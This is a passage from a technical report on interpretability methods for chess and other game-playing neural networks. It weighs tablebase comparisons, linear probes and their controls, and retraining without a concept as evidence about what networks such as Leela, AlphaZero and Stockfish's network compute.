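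These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones to measure progress. Leela made 173 mistakes with king and queen against king, where the strong network of 2021 had made none. Sadmine and colleagues do not name the network they used. They also set both engines to a rating of 2850 to match their strength, the highest rating Stockfish's option allowed.

Leela's newer transformers are much stronger players. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes one that plays about 700 Elo points better than AlphaZero's network when neither uses search. It is probably also better in endgames, but a rating is weak evidence of how well it plays positions that seldom come up in games, and Haque found the most errors in those positions.

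### What agreement supports

Comparing a network with a tablebase on every position in an endgame establishes its exact accuracy there, while a random sample gives only an estimate. If the true rate of mistakes is p, the chance that n randomly sampled positions contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100,000 positions therefore makes a mistake rate above 0.003 per cent unlikely. Queen and rook against queen has about 122 million distinct legal positions, so a network with that score could still make mistakes in some 3,700 of them.

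High agreement is also easier to achieve than it looks. In the rook endgame at the start of this report, 19 of the 21 legal moves keep the win, and even Leela's early network chose a correct move in 99.7 per cent of the rook positions. A network can score perfectly without ever giving mate, since any move that keeps the win counts as correct. Haque and colleagues left the question of how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule to future work.

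A network that always mates as fast as possible might only be looking up the answers. One of the networks in Garrido Merchán reads out stored distances to mate and forces mate from all 175,168 positions of the rook endgame in at most sixteen moves. Testing on more positions would not reveal the lookup, because that endgame has no others.

### What one wrong answer refutes

A mismatch with the tablebase can disprove a claim about how a network chooses its moves, which agreement cannot do. If Leela's policy head chose its moves in king and pawn against king by a rule that is correct in every position, it would make no mistakes there. The strong network makes five, so it does not use such a rule, however many positions it gets right.

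The refutation holds only if the label is correct under the rules the network was playing by. This is rarely in doubt for small endgames, except for very long wins that the fifty-move rule turns into draws. A defender of the claim could also object that tablebase positions lack the preceding moves, which Leela's input normally includes. This might save the claim for positions that arise in games, but not for every input, since a rule that depends only on the board would give the right answer with or without a history.

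Most claims about networks are less strict. Five mistakes would not refute the claim that "the network usually keeps its king in front of the pawn", for example. When a network's answer doesn't match the tablebase, the network may also have worked out the right answer and lost it before the output, as Sandmann and colleagues found in chess puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong at the end. The five mistakes therefore refute only a claim about the network's whole computation from board to move.

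In the queen ending above, the value head was right where the policy head was wrong, but the value head's figures came from separate runs of the network, on the positions after each check. They don't show that the network had the answer available when it was choosing between the checks, so we can't conclude that this is another case of a lost answer.

A large number of mistakes can also be evidence about the method, if rival methods would fail in different places. In one case from Haque's results, the difference in method is known. The policy head alone failed most at distances with few positions, while the same network with a search failed only at long distances, as expected of a procedure that looks a limited way ahead. Sadmine and colleagues found a more puzzling pattern in Stockfish's play with queen and rook against a pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87 per cent of the positions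 Stockfish played wrongly, compared with 57.5 per cent of those it played correctly. Something in those positions causes the engine's mistakes, but it may not be the attack on the pawn.

### Nim, where the rule is known

Most chess endgames have no known short formula for their result, so it is hard to say exactly which rule a chess network should have learned. Such a formula is known for Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

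In binary, the nim-sum of a set of heaps has a 1 in each place where an odd number of the heap sizes have a 1, and a 0 in every other place. The player to move is in a losing position exactly when the nim-sum is zero. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The eights place has one 1, the fours and twos places have two each, and the ones place has five, so the nim-sum is 1001, or nine. The player to move can win by removing the whole heap of nine, which makes the nim-sum zero.

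Each binary digit of the nim-sum is a parity, so it depends on whether a count is odd or even. Changing one bit in any heap flips the corresponding digit, so a player who can't see one of the heaps can't tell who is winning. In chess, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of the whole position.

In *Impartial Games* (2022, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style players on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started with successive odd numbers of counters (1, 3, 5 and so on), which gives 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 possible positions. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input as a sequence, with a policy head and a value head. Zhou and Riis compared its outputs with the nim-sum rule.

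The value head correctly classified positions as won or lost 90 per cent of the time with five heaps, a little over 60 per cent with six, and about 50 per cent with seven, which is no better than chance. The policy head also performed well above chance with five heaps but hardly better than chance with seven. From the seven-heap starting position, the program did not find any of the three winning moves even after four million simulations.

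The five-heap player's failure is more instructive because the player looks competent. From the starting position, it gave the winning move, taking all nine, a probability of 97.9 per cent. Yet when the heaps were 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight from the last heap, which loses. The only winning move is to take seven, and the player did not find it in four million simulations. This one position refutes the claim that the player follows the nim-sum rule. Zhou and Riis call a player that wins from the normal starting position a "champion" and one that plays correctly from every position an "expert", and matches against other players test only whether a player is a champion.

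Zhou and Riis ran two controls to find what had gone wrong. In the first, they replaced the network with lookup tables and kept the rest of the five-heap training the same. The tables' policy reached about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly twice the network's, but their value estimates were hardly better. In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to remove one counter at a time, which doesn't involve parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. They conclude that the main obstacle is learning parity, and that the network memorises common positions instead of finding the rule. They suggest combining networks with a component for exact logical operations.

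The controls support this for five heaps, where the tables are small enough to fill. They don't establish how much of the collapse at seven heaps is due to parity and how much to poor exploration or noisy training results. Zhou and Riis did not test other kinds of network in Nim. Networks can compute parity in principle, since earlier researchers had built some with fixed weights that do so perfectly. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot compute parity on boards of unlimited size, but states that the proof doesn't settle what ordinary training can learn. In one of Riis's experiments, with twenty heaps, a network that saw only the current board did poorly. Another network also saw the board before the opponent's move, which had a nim-sum of zero. It learned to restore the zero, which requires only working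 out what had changed.

Zhou and Riis also composed a chess position that works like a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela. The policy head assigned a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. The value head, however, rated the position after the winning move highly, and the search corrected the choice within a few simulations. This example shows that Leela's policy head can fail on positions of this type, but a single composed position can't show how often it does.

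### Where the labels came from

Agreement with a label means less if the network learned from that label. In AlphaZero-style training, the policy head learns to match how often the search tried each move, and the value head learns to predict the final result of the game. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games that an older network played against itself, with about 200 positions in each game. On held-out games of the same kind, a smaller version agreed with the recorded policy targets 59 per cent of the time. This figure measures how well it imitates the older network's play. If a position has three equally good winning moves, the smaller version could choose one that the older network did not and be marked wrong.

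It is unclear whether Leela's developers used tablebases to correct game results before training on them. Haque and colleagues say only that their networks learned from self-play, as AlphaZero did. If the developers did correct the results, the tablebases supplied some of the training labels as well as the test answers. Even if they did not, the training labels and test answers are not fully independent. When strong players reach a simple endgame, the game usually ends with the result the tablebase gives, so the value head learns mostly correct labels for common endgames. Many of the test positions may well have appeared in training, since Monroe and Chalmers' games contain about 100 billion positions, counting repeats, whereas Haque and colleagues' six four-piece tests contain 20.6 million.

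A ratio makes the loss of evidence explicit:

P(agreement | the network uses the claimed method) / P(agreement | it uses some other method).

Suppose the claimed method would agree with a label 99 per cent of the time. If the network was trained on that label, other methods it could have learned would also agree with it, perhaps 95 per cent of the time. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.04, so agreement barely supports the claim. If the label is independent and other methods would agree with it only half the time, the ratio is about 2, and agreement supports the claim more strongly.

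Stockfish's network is a clearer case than Leela's. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) reports that Stockfish's developers trained the network to predict what the classical, handcrafted evaluation would give after a search of moderate depth. King safety and mobility were therefore part of the number the network had to reproduce. Successful training should make its evaluation rise and fall with Stockfish's old king-safety term, so this correlation is weak evidence that the network found king safety useful for judging positions. The same correlation would be stronger evidence in a network that learned only from the results of its own games. This account describes the early networks, and the training data may have changed since.

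A training label can also be wrong about the game, in which case a network that matches it is wrong too. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela held a draw by building a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish evaluated its own advantage at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than a hundred moves. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a draw a probability of 76 per cent. A network that perfectly copied Stockfish's score would have evaluated the position as winning.

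Zhou and Riis trained the value head of their Nim network on the results of self-play games, in which both sides made mistakes, and used the nim-sum only for testing. As training went on, the seven-heap network matched its training labels better and better, while its accuracy against the nim-sum stayed close to 50 per cent.

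## Probes trained on chess labels

Comparing a network's moves with a tablebase does not examine its activations, so researchers use probes. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero for 209 labels, and later work on chess networks has largely followed their design. For example, *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses linear probes on Maia-2 for 172 exactly computed labels.

### One probe for each label, layer and checkpoint

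Of the 209 labels, 93 come from Stockfish 8. The engine has thirteen main terms, including a total score, and most of them have separate values for each player and for the middlegame and endgame. McGrath and colleagues wrote the functions for the other 116 labels. One tests whether the opponent could give mate in one move if it were their turn.

They drew 100,000 games from ChessBase's archive of human play, computed every label and every layer's activations for each position, and removed duplicate positions. They then sampled up to 100,000 of the remaining positions for training each probe and 30,000 each for tuning and testing. They balanced the sets for yes-or-no labels so that guessing would be right half the time.

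For a label with numerical values, the probe is the linear formula given earlier, g(z) = w·z + b, with the activations z taken from one layer. Training chooses w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|).

The sum runs over the N training positions, cₙ is the label of position n, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues wanted a weak probe because a powerful one could compute the label itself. For yes-or-no labels, the probe passes w·z + b through a function that turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

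The score on the test positions is

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − g(zₙ))² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average label. If three positions have labels 0, 2 and 4 and the probe gives 1, 2 and 3, the squared errors add up to 2, always guessing the average would give 8, and r² is 0.75. For yes-or-no labels the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved over the course of a million training steps. For each label, this produced a grid showing how well a probe can read the label at each layer in each saved version.

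| Label | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Score rises all the way through the network |
| Stockfish 8's threats term | Relatively low; peaks in an early layer, then falls sharply |
| One player's material | High everywhere, even on the raw input |
| Own pawns on the colour of one's only bishop | Low even at its best |

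Probes could hardly read the total score early in training. Their performance began to rise after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Performance on many other labels followed much the same course, and a second training run gave similar grids.

The probes failed disproportionately often on labels involving pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty on the probe's weights, because the board has more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe needs many weights to track them. The bishop label is also hard for a linear formula to read from the board, because whether a pawn counts depends on which colour the bishop stands on. A low score therefore means that this kind of probe could not read the label, whether or not the network computed it.

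A successful probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for the total score was furthest from the correct value. In twelve of them the probe overrated White's position, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures, because Stockfish's search plays them out first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does need to account for them. Although the probe was trained on Stockfish's score, its output in these positions was closer to AlphaZero's own evaluation.

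### What each control rules out

A probe trained on the raw input shows how well that kind of probe can predict the label without any processing by the network. If the same kind of probe scores higher at layer ten, the network has made the label easier for it to read.

"Easier" here partly means "more compact", as the labels for material show. With the usual piece values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9, the difference in material is a weighted sum over the input, which has a 1 for every piece on its square. A linear probe without a penalty would recover it perfectly from the board, but the sparse probes could read it only after the network was trained, and better in deeper layers. A rough calculation suggests that the penalty on the probe's weights is the reason. The exact formula needs a weight for every kind of piece on every square, and the sizes of these weights add up to 2,656. At the smallest λ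 that McGrath and colleagues used, 0.003, they add about 8 to the probe's loss. If the difference is typically around two pawns, and the label is in pawns, always guessing the average gives a squared error of only about 4. Dropping most of the formula therefore gives a lower loss, unless some layer holds the difference in a few activations. A rise in the score can therefore mean that the network has put into a few activations something that was already easy to compute.

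Probing an untrained network checks whether the architecture alone makes a label detectable. Random weights combine the input in thousands of ways, and some of these combinations may happen to correlate with a label. For many labels, probes on AlphaZero's untrained network scored low, so the later rise was due to training. But in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained small AlphaZero-style networks on reduced boards, and on a 6 × 6 board probes could detect a material advantage and a mate threat before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry information past each layer unchanged.

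Random labels are a weaker control than they appear. McGrath and colleagues gave each position a random number and trained probes to predict it, and the scores were zero everywhere. But memorising the numbers in the training set doesn't help a probe predict the numbers given to the test positions, so a probe that had only memorised would also have scored zero. The control can catch a mistake such as the same position turning up in both the training and test sets, but it can't show that the probe is too weak to work out a real label by itself.

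Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a more demanding control on an AlphaZero-style network for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The labels were nine patterns that players learn, such as the bridge, in which two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other to connect the pieces.

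Lovering and colleagues moved every cell to a random new place, in the same way for every board, and ran the network on the shuffled boards. These contain the same information as the originals but make no sense as Hex. A second set of probes then had to predict the original labels from the activations for the shuffled boards. The difference in accuracy between the two sets of probes is called selectivity. It is low if the pattern is so simple that a probe can pick it out of almost any encoding of the cells. Two patterns that occur along the edge of the board, where there are few possible arrangements, were easy to probe but had low selectivity for perhaps this reason. (High selectivity could in part reflect how badly the network handles boards unlike any it was trained on.)

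None of these controls rules out the possibility that a probe detects a second quantity correlated with the label. In human games, being able to take a queen is correlated with a high evaluation, in both the training and test positions. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a label from something correlated with it. The two are also hard to separate by changing the board. If a queen is pinned to its king, moving it away to make it safe from capture exposes the king to check.

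### Encoded information that may go unused

Because a network may encode a pattern without using it, Lovering and colleagues added behavioural tests. For each pattern, they built 100 boards on which the network would win if it completed the pattern and lose if it did not. In the test for the bridge, the opponent fills one of the two shared cells and the network must fill the other. By the end of training, the network could win with all the patterns that help connect pieces. It did less well with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, and still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. Probes for these patterns were also less accurate.

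The search began to pass the tests before probes could read the patterns from the network. The network learns to imitate the moves the search chooses, so Lovering and colleagues think the search found the patterns first and the network learned them later.

A network that passes both kinds of test encodes the pattern and plays as if it used it, but the encoding may not influence its play. Lovering and colleagues say they did not check whether the network misplays the boards on which the probe fails to find the pattern. They also note that a player could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by following the single rule of interrupting an opponent who is about to win.

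Conversely, good play doesn't guarantee that a probe will find even a label as basic as check. Hammersborg and Strümke's network for a 4 × 5 board drew almost all its games against itself, the correct result under perfect play, but probes could only weakly detect whether its king was in check. They detected it much better on the 6 × 6 board.

### Piece values recovered from the output

McGrath and colleagues also examined how the labels relate to AlphaZero's evaluation. For this they used no activations. They fitted the formula

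v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

to the output v of the value head, where c lists the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. They divided the weights by the weight of a pawn, and after 128,000 training steps these came close to the values that beginners learn, about three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

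A second regression used six Stockfish terms instead of the piece counts. The weights for material and space were clearly different from zero after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility were clearly different from zero after 8,000 steps, but grew substantially only from 32,000. The weight for imbalance, which compares combinations of pieces such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight, ended near zero.

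The regression uses only the labels and AlphaZero's output, so a stored table of AlphaZero's evaluations would produce the same weights. The regression therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero adds up piece values.

Piece values can even be estimated from piece counts and game results, without looking inside a network. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) did this with AlphaZero's games and obtained values of 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) used a similar method on human games from Lichess. A side with an extra rook usually wins, and any good predictor of results will reflect this. The values fitted to AlphaZero's games describe what its evaluation depends on in typical positions, but they don't show how the network computes that evaluation.

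Sandmann and colleagues measure the preferences of Leela's policy head for Stockfish 8 terms. They calculate how much each legal move would change a term and average the changes, weighted by the probabilities the network gives the moves. If it gives 80 per cent to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 20 per cent to one that lowers it by 5, its preference for king safety is +7. A network can have such a preference without computing Stockfish's term.

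### Which king safety does a probe find?

Stockfish 14.1 could evaluate a position either with its network or with its handcrafted terms. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) ran both on 100,000 positions and measured how much each handcrafted term helps to predict each evaluation. Their measure, the Shapley value, is the gain in r² from adding the term, averaged over every possible combination of the others.

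| Term | Share for the network | Share for the handcrafted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The "winnable" term mainly lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win. A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can stop from promoting. King safety contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the handcrafted one, the largest drop of any term.

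Pálsson and Björnsson report that the terms together explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. This is hard to reconcile with their figures, because Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full regression, and the network's thirteen values add up to 0.75. The two numbers may come from different regressions. Either way, any weighted sum of the old terms leaves a good deal of the network's evaluation unexplained.

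They also trained probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. The input matters here because its format is unusually rich. Every term was easier to read after the first layer, but the score for "winnable" more than quadrupled while the score for space hardly changed. The probes for king safety and threats did comparatively poorly in most phases of the game. The uneven improvement fits the idea that a network encodes best what matters most for its evaluation. Probe scores alone cannot test that idea, but researchers can test it by intervening on the trained network's activations or by retraining the network without a concept.

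Pálsson and Björnsson think the network has a better way of judging king safety than the handcrafted term, rather than neglecting it. They looked at positions in which the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better. The handcrafted term often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the network's output. Pálsson and Björnsson did not find a separate quantity for king safety inside the network, and a network could evaluate attacks well without one.

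If the network has its own king-safety score, a probe for Stockfish's king-safety term measures that score only indirectly. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.6 and nothing else in the layer helps the probe. Then the best r² a linear probe can reach is 0.6², or 0.36. A network that encoded Stockfish's term itself, but with a lot of noise, could give the same r², so r² cannot distinguish a clear encoding of a different concept from a poor encoding of the labelled one.

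A probe's score can fall because the network has improved. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish 8's threats term became easier to read from AlphaZero for much of its training, then harder as the network grew stronger. This would happen if AlphaZero had come to assess threats better than Stockfish, but also if it had stopped tracking threats separately. Exact rule-based labels help here because they involve no judgment that the network could improve on. Probes could read with high accuracy whether a player can capture the queen, so AlphaZero's network does encode at least some threats.

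### Scores that fall with depth

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that probe accuracy declined across the layers of a transformer with 270 million parameters. The network reads a written description of the position and plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18 for six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. The labels came from a published collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme, so they are human judgements rather than values computed from the board. Accuracy was around 80 to 85 per cent in the early layers and typically 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

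Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The rules are otherwise almost the same, but memorised openings don't help, and the network plays much worse. Experts labelled 240 positions, forty for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. The accuracy of a logistic probe, the kind McGrath and colleagues used for yes-or-no labels, fell from 79.6 to 67.9 per cent for knight outposts, but only from 70.6 to 69.2 per cent for control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but across all their probes and concepts it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

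Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers move away from human concepts. Another possible explanation for the Chess960 result is that the network encodes outposts in both kinds of position but in different directions, so a probe fitted to one kind misses the other. Training new probes on Chess960 would test this, and when they did so, the accuracy for outposts was even lower, at 58.9 per cent. But with only forty examples of each concept and 1,024 activations, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. They also report no controls with raw input, an untrained network or random labels, so it is unclear how much of the early layers' accuracy is due to the network.

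The decline with depth could mean that the network drops the concept after earlier layers have used it, or that later layers keep it in a form that the probes miss. Two of the three probes read only the activations at the end of the input, where the network processes the move it has chosen, so they could have missed information about an outpost that was still present at the squares involved. The third probe, a small neural network, read the activations at all positions in the input, and its accuracy also fell with depth. But it was the least accurate of the three throughout, even though it could have done about as well as the logistic probe by ignoring everything except the end of the input. Its lower accuracy suggests that it was badly fitted, which makes its decline poor evidence that the concept was gone.

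AlphaZero's later layers show similar declines for some labels, and McGrath and colleagues mention both explanations. In their example of how a sparse probe can miss information, a group of activations marks the square of a queen that the player can capture. The sparsity penalty may leave the probe with weights only for squares where queens often stand, so it would miss captures on other squares even though the layer encodes them all.

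Other results help to choose between the explanations for two of the labels. Imbalance becomes unreadable in the last layers and has almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation, which fits the idea that the network drops it. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of pieces to the position, also becomes harder to read in the later layers of the fully trained network. But the network can't simply have dropped material, since material predicts its evaluation better than anything else, and the plain difference in piece values becomes easier to read with depth. The most likely explanation is that the network's way of valuing pieces increasingly differs from Stockfish's, rather than that the information is lost or hidden.

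If a label is hard to read at layer 12 of AlphaZero and easy again at layer 15, it must have been present at layer 12 in some other form, because no layer can restore information that the previous layer lost. A score that stays low through the last layer doesn't show whether the information was lost. A more flexible probe might then succeed, but the more flexible a probe is, the more likely it is to have computed the label itself from whatever information about the board remains.

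### Labels from the network's own value head

All the labels so far are facts about the game or numbers from another program. Labels can also be outputs of the network under study, or of a partner network. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used such labels in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, which studies agents that play the video game Pong. The agent they mainly studied has one network that chooses moves and another that estimates how well the player is doing. To find out whether the move-choosing network also contains such an estimate, they trained probes on it with the other network's estimates as labels. The probes' outputs matched those estimates, though they did not measure how closely.

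They then tried to find the estimate without labels. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two players' values at any moment should add up to zero, so they trained a probe to produce pairs of numbers that did this and were clearly different from zero. The method worked in late layers of the network that estimates value. In the network that chooses moves, the probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both quantities also change sign when the players swap places, so the probe met its training goal with the wrong concept. A probe trained with labels finds something that matches the labels, but this may also be a combination of other quantities, such as the ball's position and direction.

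Labels from a tablebase can show whether a network encodes who is winning, while labels from the network's value head can show whether another part of the network encodes the value head's estimate, even when that estimate is wrong. In Pong, the value estimates were often poor, staying near even until the ball had passed a paddle.

A chess network's evaluation of a position can differ greatly from the result under perfect play. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles that Leela solves in a middle layer but gets wrong at the output. The side to move has a clearly winning move in these positions, yet the value head gives it an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent, which rises to 75.6 per cent after the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the value head learns how games turn out under the kind of play it was trained on, not under perfect play. For many of these puzzles,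 a probe trained on "this position is won" and a probe trained on the value head's output would therefore have to give opposite answers to match their own labels.

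## Retraining Stockfish's network without a concept

The probe results for Stockfish's network fit the idea that a network encodes best what matters most for its evaluation. Testing this requires a separate measure of how much a concept matters. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson measured this by training copies of the network on data without any positions that show a given concept. They played each copy against a normally trained network and compared the rating points it lost with how well probes could read the concept.

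### The idea in language research

Pálsson and Björnsson took the idea from work on language. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in such data, so it can't help with the task. Probes still told past from present about as well in these networks as in networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. In one design, the accuracies were 82.8 and 82.9 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

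Much of the information about tense came from the networks' word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 61–64 per cent, but it was again almost the same whether or not tense varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with fewer units encoded it less.

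A probe can therefore succeed on a property that was useless in training. For most language tasks, it is hard to say how useful a property such as tense is, but in chess we can measure a property's usefulness by having programs play each other.

### Six concepts and their price in Elo

Pálsson and Björnsson used Stockfish 15.1 and training positions generated by Leela. The training program skipped every position that showed the chosen concept and drew others until each batch of 16,384 was full, so all the networks trained on the same number of positions. The skipped positions always made up less than 14 per cent of the data. Training one network took about twelve hours on a single graphics card, according to Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024). Each network trained without a concept then played 9,000 games against the normal network, 3,000 at each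 search depth of 14, 15 and 16.

| Concept | Positions removed from training | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
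| Five dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson made up the pawn concept as one that should be irrelevant, and the loss from leaving it out is within the margin of error. This suggests that leaving out an arbitrary set of positions does little harm. The ranking of the other concepts mostly agrees with chess books, which value two bishops highly because together they cover squares of both colours. The difference between rooks and knights is too small to be meaningful.

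They also estimated each network's piece values with a regression on piece counts, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero. The copy trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight. One would hope to see such specific errors if the removal had worked as intended. But the copy trained without rook-pair advantages valued a second rook about as much as the normal network did and still lost 11.7 Elo, so its weakness must lie in something that average piece values don't show.

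### Importance and probe accuracy

To see whether probes would have predicted these losses, Pálsson and Björnsson trained them on the output of the network's second layer, using a million positions from human games on Lichess. They used a linear probe, one made of decision trees, and a small neural network with two hidden layers. Queen advantage was the easiest concept to read and the pawn concept the hardest, as expected if probe accuracy predicts Elo loss. The bishop pair and the knight pair were almost equally easy to read, but the bishop pair was worth about twice as much Elo.

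They ran the same probes on the retrained copies. Accuracy for the missing concept was clearly lower in the copies trained without queen advantage or the bishop pair, but it hardly changed in the copies trained without less important concepts. A network whose training data contained no knight-pair advantage therefore encoded that advantage about as readably as the normal network, much like the networks trained only on the past tense.

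The next table gives the correlations of Elo loss with the probe's accuracy on the normal network, the drop in accuracy from the normal network to the copy, and the gain in accuracy over an untrained network.

| Probe | Plain accuracy | Drop after removal | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

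Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not help. A concept can become easier to read from the network during training without helping it play. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that plain accuracy is an unreliable guide to a concept's importance. They recommend using the drop after removal, measured with a neural network probe, wherever retraining is possible.

### How much six concepts can support

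Each of these correlations rests on six points. The usual way to find a 95 per cent interval for a correlation r from n points is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back. With n = 6 the margin is 1.13. For r = 0.69, z is 0.85, and the interval for r runs from about −0.28 to 0.96. For r = 0.92 it runs from about 0.43 to 0.99.

The linear probe data therefore fit both an almost perfect agreement between accuracy and importance and a weak negative relation. The drop after removal seems to be related to Elo loss, but the relation could be anything from moderate to nearly exact. Even these intervals probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The formula is only approximate for so few points, 0.92 is the highest of nine correlations, and Pálsson and Björnsson chose concepts because they expected them to differ in importance.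 The queen alone accounts for more than half of the variance in Elo loss.

Prediction errors support a similar conclusion. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a line to five of the concepts, used it to predict the Elo loss of the sixth, and repeated this for each concept. Predictions from plain accuracy were off by an average of 8.8 to 9.8 Elo, depending on the probe. Guessing the average loss of the other five would have been off by 10.2, so plain accuracy was barely better than having no probe. Predictions from the drop in the neural network probe's accuracy were off by an average of 3.7 Elo.

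However, the drop comes from the same retrained copy as the Elo loss, so a copy that happened to train badly could do worse on both, and the two would then agree for a reason unrelated to the concept. Anyone who can compute the drop also already has the copy, and can find out what the concept was worth by having it play.

### A board squeezed into 32 numbers

A separate experiment, in which Pálsson and Björnsson knew that the information was present, better supports the case against linear probes. They trained an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The input was a chess position written as 768 ones and zeros, one for each kind of piece on each square, and the narrowest layer had 32 units. By the end of training, the network reproduced 99.7 per cent of the values correctly.

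After each round of training, they probed the narrow layer and the reproduced board for two labels, whether White has a queen and whether White has a queen on d1. The network computes the reproduced board from the narrow layer's 32 numbers alone, so by the data processing inequality, any information about the queen in the reproduced board must also be in the narrow layer.

The linear probe's accuracy on the narrow layer rose and then fell for both labels. Meanwhile, accuracy on the reproduced board either kept rising or stayed at 100 per cent, so the information was still getting through. Only the neural network probe followed the trend correctly. Pálsson's thesis explains that the information may merely have changed from a linear to a non-linear form, and connects this with the labels that became harder to read from AlphaZero as it trained.

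The experiment proves that a linear probe's score can fall even when the network has kept the information. It is less clear whether this happened in AlphaZero, because its layers are far wider and the network is under less pressure to pack information tightly. The neural network probe may have computed the label "White has a queen" itself, so its success doesn't show that the narrow layer has a separate quantity for it.

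### What the Elo loss measures

An Elo loss compares the play of two networks, which depends only on their outputs. Networks A and B from the theory section compute the same evaluation in different ways, so they would score the same against any retrained copy. The 21.7 Elo loss for the bishop pair therefore measures how much bishop-pair examples help in training a network of this design. It is not evidence that the normal network has an internal quantity for the bishop pair, or that such a quantity affects its output.

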